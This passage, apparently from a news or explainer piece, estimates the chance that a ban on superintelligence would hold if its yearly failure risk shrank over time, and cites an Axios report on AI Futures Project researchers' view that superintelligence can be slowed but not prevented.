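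A ban with any constant risk of failure, however small, would eventually fail. But if the risk started at 1.4% a year and halved every 20 years, the ban would have about a 66% chance of never failing. The risk could fall like this if the norm against superintelligence grew stronger and governments got better at enforcing the ban, but improvements in training methods would push it up. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project's researchers think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it.
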